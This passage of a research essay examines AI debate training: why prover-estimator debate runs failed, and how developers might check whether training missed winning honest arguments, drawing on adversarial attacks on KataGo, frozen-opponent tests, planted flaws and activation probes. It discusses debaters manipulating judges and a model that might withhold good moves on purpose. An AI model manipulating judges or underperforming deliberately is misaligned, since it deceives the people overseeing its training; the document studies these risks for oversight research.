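Letting the solver speak last could remove one of the two incentives that Wells and colleagues blame. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning, its verdicts stayed more accurate with a rebuttal by the solver than with a critique alone. With the rebuttal, the solver became nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate before the normal judge. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference. Elasky and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from rebuttals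 between untrained models, but they caution in their informal account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, against concluding that rebuttals are useless in training.

In its rebuttals, the solver used bold type and capital letters and made accusations against the critic. But the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did after a critique alone, so the extra speech improved the verdicts even though both players were still trying to manipulate the judge.

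Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver. In best-of-N experiments, Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic helped, but that selecting stronger critiques added no measurable benefit.

The two results may be compatible. In best-of-N, the solver picks the most convincing of a few solutions to one question and carries nothing over to the next. In reinforcement learning, the solver can discover a weakness in a frozen critic and exploit it on thousands of problems. If this explains the difference, even a critic whose first critiques were good enough has to keep learning, because the solver's tricks keep changing. But Kenton and colleagues give few details of their frozen-critic runs, so this is a guess.

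### A prover that barely moved

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained players for prover–estimator debate, using the same collection of story questions as Arnesen and colleagues. Both players started from a Llama model with one billion parameters, and later experiments used models with three and eight billion.

Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct. The prover split the claim into parts, the estimator gave each part a probability, and the prover chose one part to split again, until the debate reached a fixed depth. A stronger model then ruled on the last subclaim several times, and the majority decided. The estimator learned directly from these rulings by reducing the squared difference between them and its probabilities. The prover learned through GRPO, with rewards for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for splitting claims in ways that led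 to correct answers, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Neither player learned much. The prover's KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far its probabilities had moved, stayed almost flat. Its average reward was mostly negative for the smallest model and close to zero for the larger ones. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate after training with the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near one half, even though it could read the story. The prover's first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and its next subclaim had little to do with the first.

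A prover that drifts like this rarely tries the honest strategy, which requires splitting the claim sensibly at every level. If a small model writes a sensible split 30% of the time, both splits in a two-level debate are sensible 9% of the time. Guan and Hou ran three debates for each question, so about three-quarters of these groups of three would contain no debate with two sensible splits. When such a debate did occur, the reward did not directly favour it for being on topic.

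The prover also had few chances to learn, because it received an update only once every five iterations, or 20 updates in 100 iterations. The eight-billion-parameter model trained for 120 iterations over four days, which would be 24 prover updates if the schedule was the same. Wells and colleagues ran about 100 updates with 512 debates in each. After only 20 updates, and with a penalty on KL divergence, a flat KL divergence is unsurprising whatever the incentives.

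### Why some runs learned and others didn't

The table sets out the runs by what the players started with and what became of honest play.

| Run | Players at the start | Exchange | Source of the reward | Honest play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues, images | Untrained networks | One message | Learned verifier | Found |
| Kirchner and colleagues | GPT-4-family models | One solution | Learned verifier and true answers | Strengthened with the help of true answers |
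| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama3-8B after demonstrations | Two speeches each | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | Quoting strengthened, little sign of refutation |
| Hammond and Adam-Day, graphs with two cooperating provers | Small networks | Several messages | Learned verifier | Missed |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Two or three messages | Weaker frozen judge | Strengthened in the solver, partly lost in the critic |
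| Wells and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Two or four messages | Weaker or equal frozen judge | Strengthened in the solver, lost in the critic |
| Guan and Hou | Llama models, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Shallow tree of subclaims | Stronger model's rulings on the last subclaim | Rarely tried |

Model size can't fully explain Guan and Hou's result, because Arnesen and colleagues also used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the same collection of stories, and their debaters clearly learned to win. Their model had already been trained on human and GPT-4 debates. It only had to defend an answer with quotations, and it trained on about 15,000 pairs of speeches. Guan and Hou's prover had no demonstrations of how to split a claim and received far fewer updates. A small model may be good enough for one format but unable to start learning in another.

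Starting skill fits the pattern better. Kenton and colleagues' solver was right on most problems before training, and Wells and colleagues' solver could do most of its problems given enough space. In both cases, the reward only had to be higher for good attempts than for bad ones. The small networks of Anil and colleagues had no skill at first, but they had so few possible messages that they could find good ones by chance. Guan and Hou's players had neither advantage. The comparison is only suggestive, because no two of these runs differ in just one respect.

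Noise in the final rulings could have made things worse. Suppose the estimator gives every subclaim a probability of one half. Under the protocol's betting rule, the prover gains 0.5 if it bets the right way and loses 0.5 otherwise. A prover that judges subclaims correctly 60% of the time then earns 0.1 per debate on average, and it takes about 100 debates to distinguish that clearly from luck. If the stronger model's ruling is wrong one time in five, the average falls to 0.06 and it takes about 275 debates. Guan and Hou's actual reward was more complicated, but they too describe it as noisy and only weakly related to correctness.

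The type of task probably mattered as well. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the right one, and the judge can see when a solution skips a step. A question about a story, such as why a family is travelling, is harder to divide into parts that are true or false by themselves. When a subclaim is only loosely related to the claim it came from, a judge who rules on it perfectly still learns little about the original answer.

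Guan and Hou go further and argue that the failure they observed is structural, not a product of scale or implementation, because the incentives that hold at equilibrium don't translate into anything gradient-based training can learn. As evidence, they show that the theory's assumptions about calibrated estimates, stable splits, best responses and reliable rulings all broke down, and that the larger models did no better.

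The limitations that Guan and Hou list undercut this. They include small models, limited computing power, shallow trees and no direct training in how to split a claim. These are matters of scale and implementation, and Guan and Hou say that they likely contributed to the lack of learning. The estimator's failure is especially hard to call structural. It learned from labelled examples like any classifier, so its lack of progress probably comes from a weak model, noisy labels or too little training, and may have nothing to do with the game's incentives. Guan and Hou also write in their abstract that the players converged to strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing, but the prover stayed close to its starting point, so it hardly converged to a new strategy.

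As next steps, Guan and Hou propose first checking that the final rulings are reliable, then selecting debates with sensible splits, training the estimator until its probabilities are accurate, and training the prover against a frozen copy of it. These experiments would test the claim properly. If a capable prover still failed to learn under those conditions, the structural explanation would look much stronger. Guan and Hou also describe an ordinary debate between the same small models as a baseline but give no results for it. If that baseline had also failed, the prover–estimator rules would be an unlikely cause.

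Lechner and colleagues proved for a very small game that a good equilibrium need not be learnable, and Hammond and Adam-Day's graphs provide an example with neural networks, so this general point doesn't depend on Guan and Hou's experiment. Their experiment shows, more narrowly, that prover–estimator debate may never get far enough for its incentives to matter when the players are weak, the rulings are noisy and there are few updates.

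Most of the positive results come from short exchanges about problems that someone can check, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which reviews several of these runs, still describes preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge. Short exchanges also require little exploration. If an honest argument takes two right moves and the critic makes each with probability 0.5, 99% of groups of 16 debates contain at least one complete honest argument. If it takes ten, only 1.6% do. Kenton and colleagues' debates, with their two or three messages, are much closer to the first case, so their success is weak evidence of whether training would find all ten moves.

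## How to tell whether training has missed a winning honest argument

Training will probably find honest arguments that take only two or three moves. For longer disputes, a developer needs a way to check whether it has found them. Developers usually judge that training has finished when the reward curve stops rising, but a flat curve is very weak evidence that training has found a winning honest argument if one exists.

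The critic with p = 0.95 wins 60% of debates with the honest opening and 50% with the false one. The slope of its win rate during training contains the factor h(1 − h), where h is the share of honest openings, so the curve is as flat at h = 0.001 as at h = 0.999. It levels off at 50% in the first case and 60% in the second, but a developer who doesn't know that 60% is possible can't tell whether training has found the honest argument or missed it. Hammond and Adam-Day's flat curves were similarly hard to tell apart.

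*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose progress stalled before it reached its limit. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and stalled after 3,000 training steps with 16 rollouts per prompt. With 512 rollouts per prompt, its mathematics scores rose again, while a run that stayed at 16 got worse. Both runs used a context window twice as long as before the stall, so the longer window alone probably doesn't explain the difference. For the critic with p = 0.5, going from 16 to 512 rollouts would raise the share of groups containing a complete honest line from 1.6% to 39%.

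### What would count as a guarantee

Buhl and colleagues call for exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the models "are not foregoing high reward from unexplored strategies". They consider this a major gap because they don't know how to get robust guarantees. A model might also withhold good moves on purpose, and a strong enough guarantee would have to rule that out.

Such a guarantee concerns reward, not honesty, so Buhl and colleagues consider it much more useful when developers can trust the reward.

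They list six early ideas for getting guarantees and strongly expect that researchers will need new ways of looking inside models. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists several of the same ideas as open problems. The table covers the main ideas, along with cross-play and planted flaws.

| Test | What it needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
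| More sampling from a trusted model | A model that developers trust to do its best, and a reliable way to score its attempts | Proposed |
| Training one player against a frozen opponent | A saved copy of the opponent and a second training run | Tried in Go and other games, proposed for debate |
| Cross-play between checkpoints | Saved versions of both players | Tried in debate |
| Planted flaws | Arguments with errors in known places | Only loosely approximated in debate |
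| Predicting the returns to exploration | Records of searches that did and didn't pay off | Proposed |
| Evidence from the model's internals | Access to activations or weights, and often labelled examples | Tried on factual questions, proposed for training |

### What a thousand failures rule out

The simplest check is to let a model make many more attempts and count the honest wins. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then N attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest success rate that N failures leave plausible:

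q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

After N failures and no successes, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/N. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is poor for very small N. The exact limit after eight failures is 31%, which is why *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) notes that a group of eight attempts can't distinguish a tiny success rate from zero.

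A thousand failures lower the limit to 0.3%, or about one in 330. That doesn't exclude the critic with p = 0.5, which completes the honest line once in 1,024 debates and would fail a thousand times in a row 38% of the time. Excluding it takes about 3,070 attempts. If the critic also has to guess the false step out of a thousand, the number rises to about three million. Without that guess, a line of forty moves would take about three trillion.

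The bound applies to the average success rate across the problems in the sample. If the critic makes ten attempts at each of a hundred proofs and never succeeds, it could still have a 25% success rate on one of those proofs and zero on all the others. Somebody also has to recognise an honest win. With a judge that errs 10% of the time, a thousand attempts produce about a hundred mistaken wins, and a person may have to read all the apparent wins to find the one that is sound.

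Buhl and colleagues propose sampling many attempts from a trusted model and keeping the best, to estimate how much reward extra search can find. If the trusted model's best attempts score clearly higher than the trained policy does, training has missed something. If they don't, that is much weaker evidence that training has missed nothing, because a trusted model is likely to be older or smaller and may lack the same argument. Foster and colleagues' lower bound implies that an argument a model almost never makes can be as hard to find by sampling in a test as in training.

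The best-of-N study by Arcadia Alignment gives an idea of how expensive it would be to search for missed strategies, though that wasn't the study's purpose. Its solutions, critiques and rebuttals took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question. The number of calls grows exponentially with the number of turns. If the critic had twenty alternatives for each of its ten replies, the tree would have about ten trillion branches, even with only one answer from the defender each time.

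### Training against a frozen opponent

A developer can also freeze one player and keep training the other against it. If the player in training starts to win more, the two were not at an equilibrium. To look for a missed refutation, the developer would freeze the defender and train the critic. Anil and colleagues used this kind of test on their verifier.

Researchers who work on games use the result to measure exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains opponents against saved versions of a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The opponents won less from later versions than from earlier ones, which suggests the program was becoming harder to exploit. The paper treats their winnings as a lower bound, since a better opponent might win more. *GARIP* (2026) compares training methods on four board games. At Hex, opponents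 beat the frozen players about 90% of the time, whichever method had produced those players. The paper attributes this to too little training.

### What self-play missed in Go

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents* expects that enough self-play will explore games such as Go and chess sufficiently to reach superhuman strength. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, did reach superhuman strength through self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues then froze a copy of KataGo and trained new networks to beat it.

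One of these attackers tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. After Wang and colleagues prohibited such passes, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained another attacker against the patched program. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With ten million steps per move, KataGo still lost 36 games out of 50. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

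The winning line was not difficult to play. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. The attacker had found a way to beat KataGo, not a better way to play Go in general, since it loses to amateurs. KataGo had not learned the defence, presumably because self-play seldom led to such positions. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

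Several features of the training helped the attacker find what self-play had missed. The attacker started from random weights, which encouraged it to explore, and played early versions of KataGo before later ones. It also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and it could learn even from lost games because its training included side tasks such as predicting who would own each point on the board. A debate version of the test could also increase the difficulty gradually, by first training the critic against an early defender that gives up sooner. Without such help, a new critic with p = 0.5 would have as few honest wins to learn from as the old one.

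Debate also lacks a reliable way to decide who won, which Go has. A critic that starts to beat a frozen defender may have found the honest refutation or a new way to fool the judge, and the win rate alone can't distinguish the two.

### Defences that held only against known attacks

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. Like a guided prefix, this gave the program practice in situations it wouldn't have reached alone. The known attacker almost stopped winning, but after further training against the defended program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 steps of search.

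*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested a longer-running version of this defence and two others. The original attacker won no games against a KataGo that had practised on ring positions, but after more training it won 92%. The second defence alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. With 512 steps of search, the final defender lost 81% of games to a separately trained attacker that had used less than 5% as much computation as the defender. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which learned from its own self-play. It lost 78% of games to a ring attack even with 65,536 steps of search.

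The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack, and a defender could learn to beat any fixed attack with little compute. Since the weakness survived the change of network, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that meets only opponents of its own strength and way of reasoning may explore too little and get stuck in a local equilibrium. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of self-play, and they also mention deep learning in general as a possible cause.

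Their nine rounds also show how a frozen-opponent test can give false reassurance. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the defenders they had trained on, so those defenders looked robust. The ninth attacker beat all of those defenders, even when the defenders searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. The final defender held off two separately trained attackers when it searched deeply, but at 65,536 search steps it lost 42% of games to the ninth. A developer who runs this test on a debater would need several critics with different starting points, and could still fail to find a critic that beats the debater.

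### Playing old versions against new ones

Cross-play, in which saved versions of the players (checkpoints) debate each other, needs no further training. Arnesen and colleagues measured their debaters' skill by their win rates against other checkpoints. Kenton and colleagues' heat map of win rates suggested to them that learning had levelled off, and it showed no clear cycles.

Cross-play helps to detect players that cycle through the same strategies or forget how to beat old opponents. But each version met only opponents from within 5% of the run, so the map could miss a strategy that the critic knew at 20% of the run and had lost by 60%. Noise can also hide small changes in win rate. A difference between win rates of 50% and 55% is statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if each of the two pairings has about 770 debates.

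Cross-play can't reveal a strategy that neither player ever used. Tseng and colleagues' final defender beat every attacker from the first eight rounds, so it would have looked excellent in cross-play, but a newly trained attacker still beat it.

### Flaws that the developer planted

Developers can use planted flaws to test the trained critic as well as to produce demonstrations. The developer knows that a true objection to each altered proof exists, and counts how often the critic names the altered step and wins. If the critic fails on all 300 such proofs in a test, its success rate on them is below about 1%. If it succeeds on 30, the rate is probably between 7% and 14%.

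A failure could still have several causes, and a second critic that knows where the flaw is can help separate them. If this critic often wins against the same frozen defender, the judge can follow the honest argument, and the trained critic wasn't making it. If the informed critic also loses, finding the false step would not have been enough, and the problem is in the judge or the replies.

Even a large gap between the two critics doesn't prove that training missed a feasible strategy, because finding the flaw may take more computation than any player has. Testing with flaws that a known search can find using the computation available to the players would avoid this problem. A good score can also mislead, because planted errors may leave traces that natural ones don't.

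Kenton and colleagues came close to such a test when they instructed the solver to give wrong answers. But they measured the solver's accuracy and the quality of the verdicts, not how many of the deliberate errors the critic exposed. The solver also stopped making these errors as training went on, so it was a poor source of planted flaws.

### Predicting what more exploration would find

Buhl and colleagues and UK AISI also suggest training a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. This model could replace much of the compute-intensive sampling. It would learn from successful and unsuccessful past searches, but its training data would record a search that missed a winning argument as a case where there was nothing to find.

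A prediction learned from self-play can be badly wrong in unfamiliar positions. In games that KataGo lost to the ring attack, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game. Often the estimate did not reflect the danger until one move before the capture.

### Looking inside the model

A model may contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its sampled answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with seven to nine billion parameters roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate whether an answer is correct. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

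Some of these cases may be due to luck, especially where the model kept repeating a few wrong answers. The gap between how well the probe ranked answers and how well the models' output probabilities did also varied a lot, averaging 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a thousand failures as proof that a model doesn't know the answer. Something similar may be true of debate, since Kenton and colleagues' label-trained critic could classify solutions much more easily than it could persuade the judge.

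This kind of probe needs labelled examples and can only rank answers that somebody supplies. Gekhman and colleagues had to add the missing true answers by hand. For the long proof, a developer could list all thousand steps and see whether a probe picks out the false one. If it did, the critic would have information it wasn't using, but it might still be unable to give the ten replies.

Other proposals involve examining the weights. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about AISI's plans, Pfau suggests changing the weights slightly in well-chosen directions and checking whether performance that looks converged holds up. The idea draws on singular learning theory, which connects the geometry of the loss around a model's weights to how the model learns. Buhl and colleagues would use the same theory to look for additional training data with an unusually large effect on reward.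 Pfau says that researchers are still "pretty far" from such results. Small changes to the weights may also reveal little about a rare strategy. For the critic with p = 0.95, a change that doubled honest openings from one in a thousand to two in a thousand would raise the win rate by only 0.01 percentage points.
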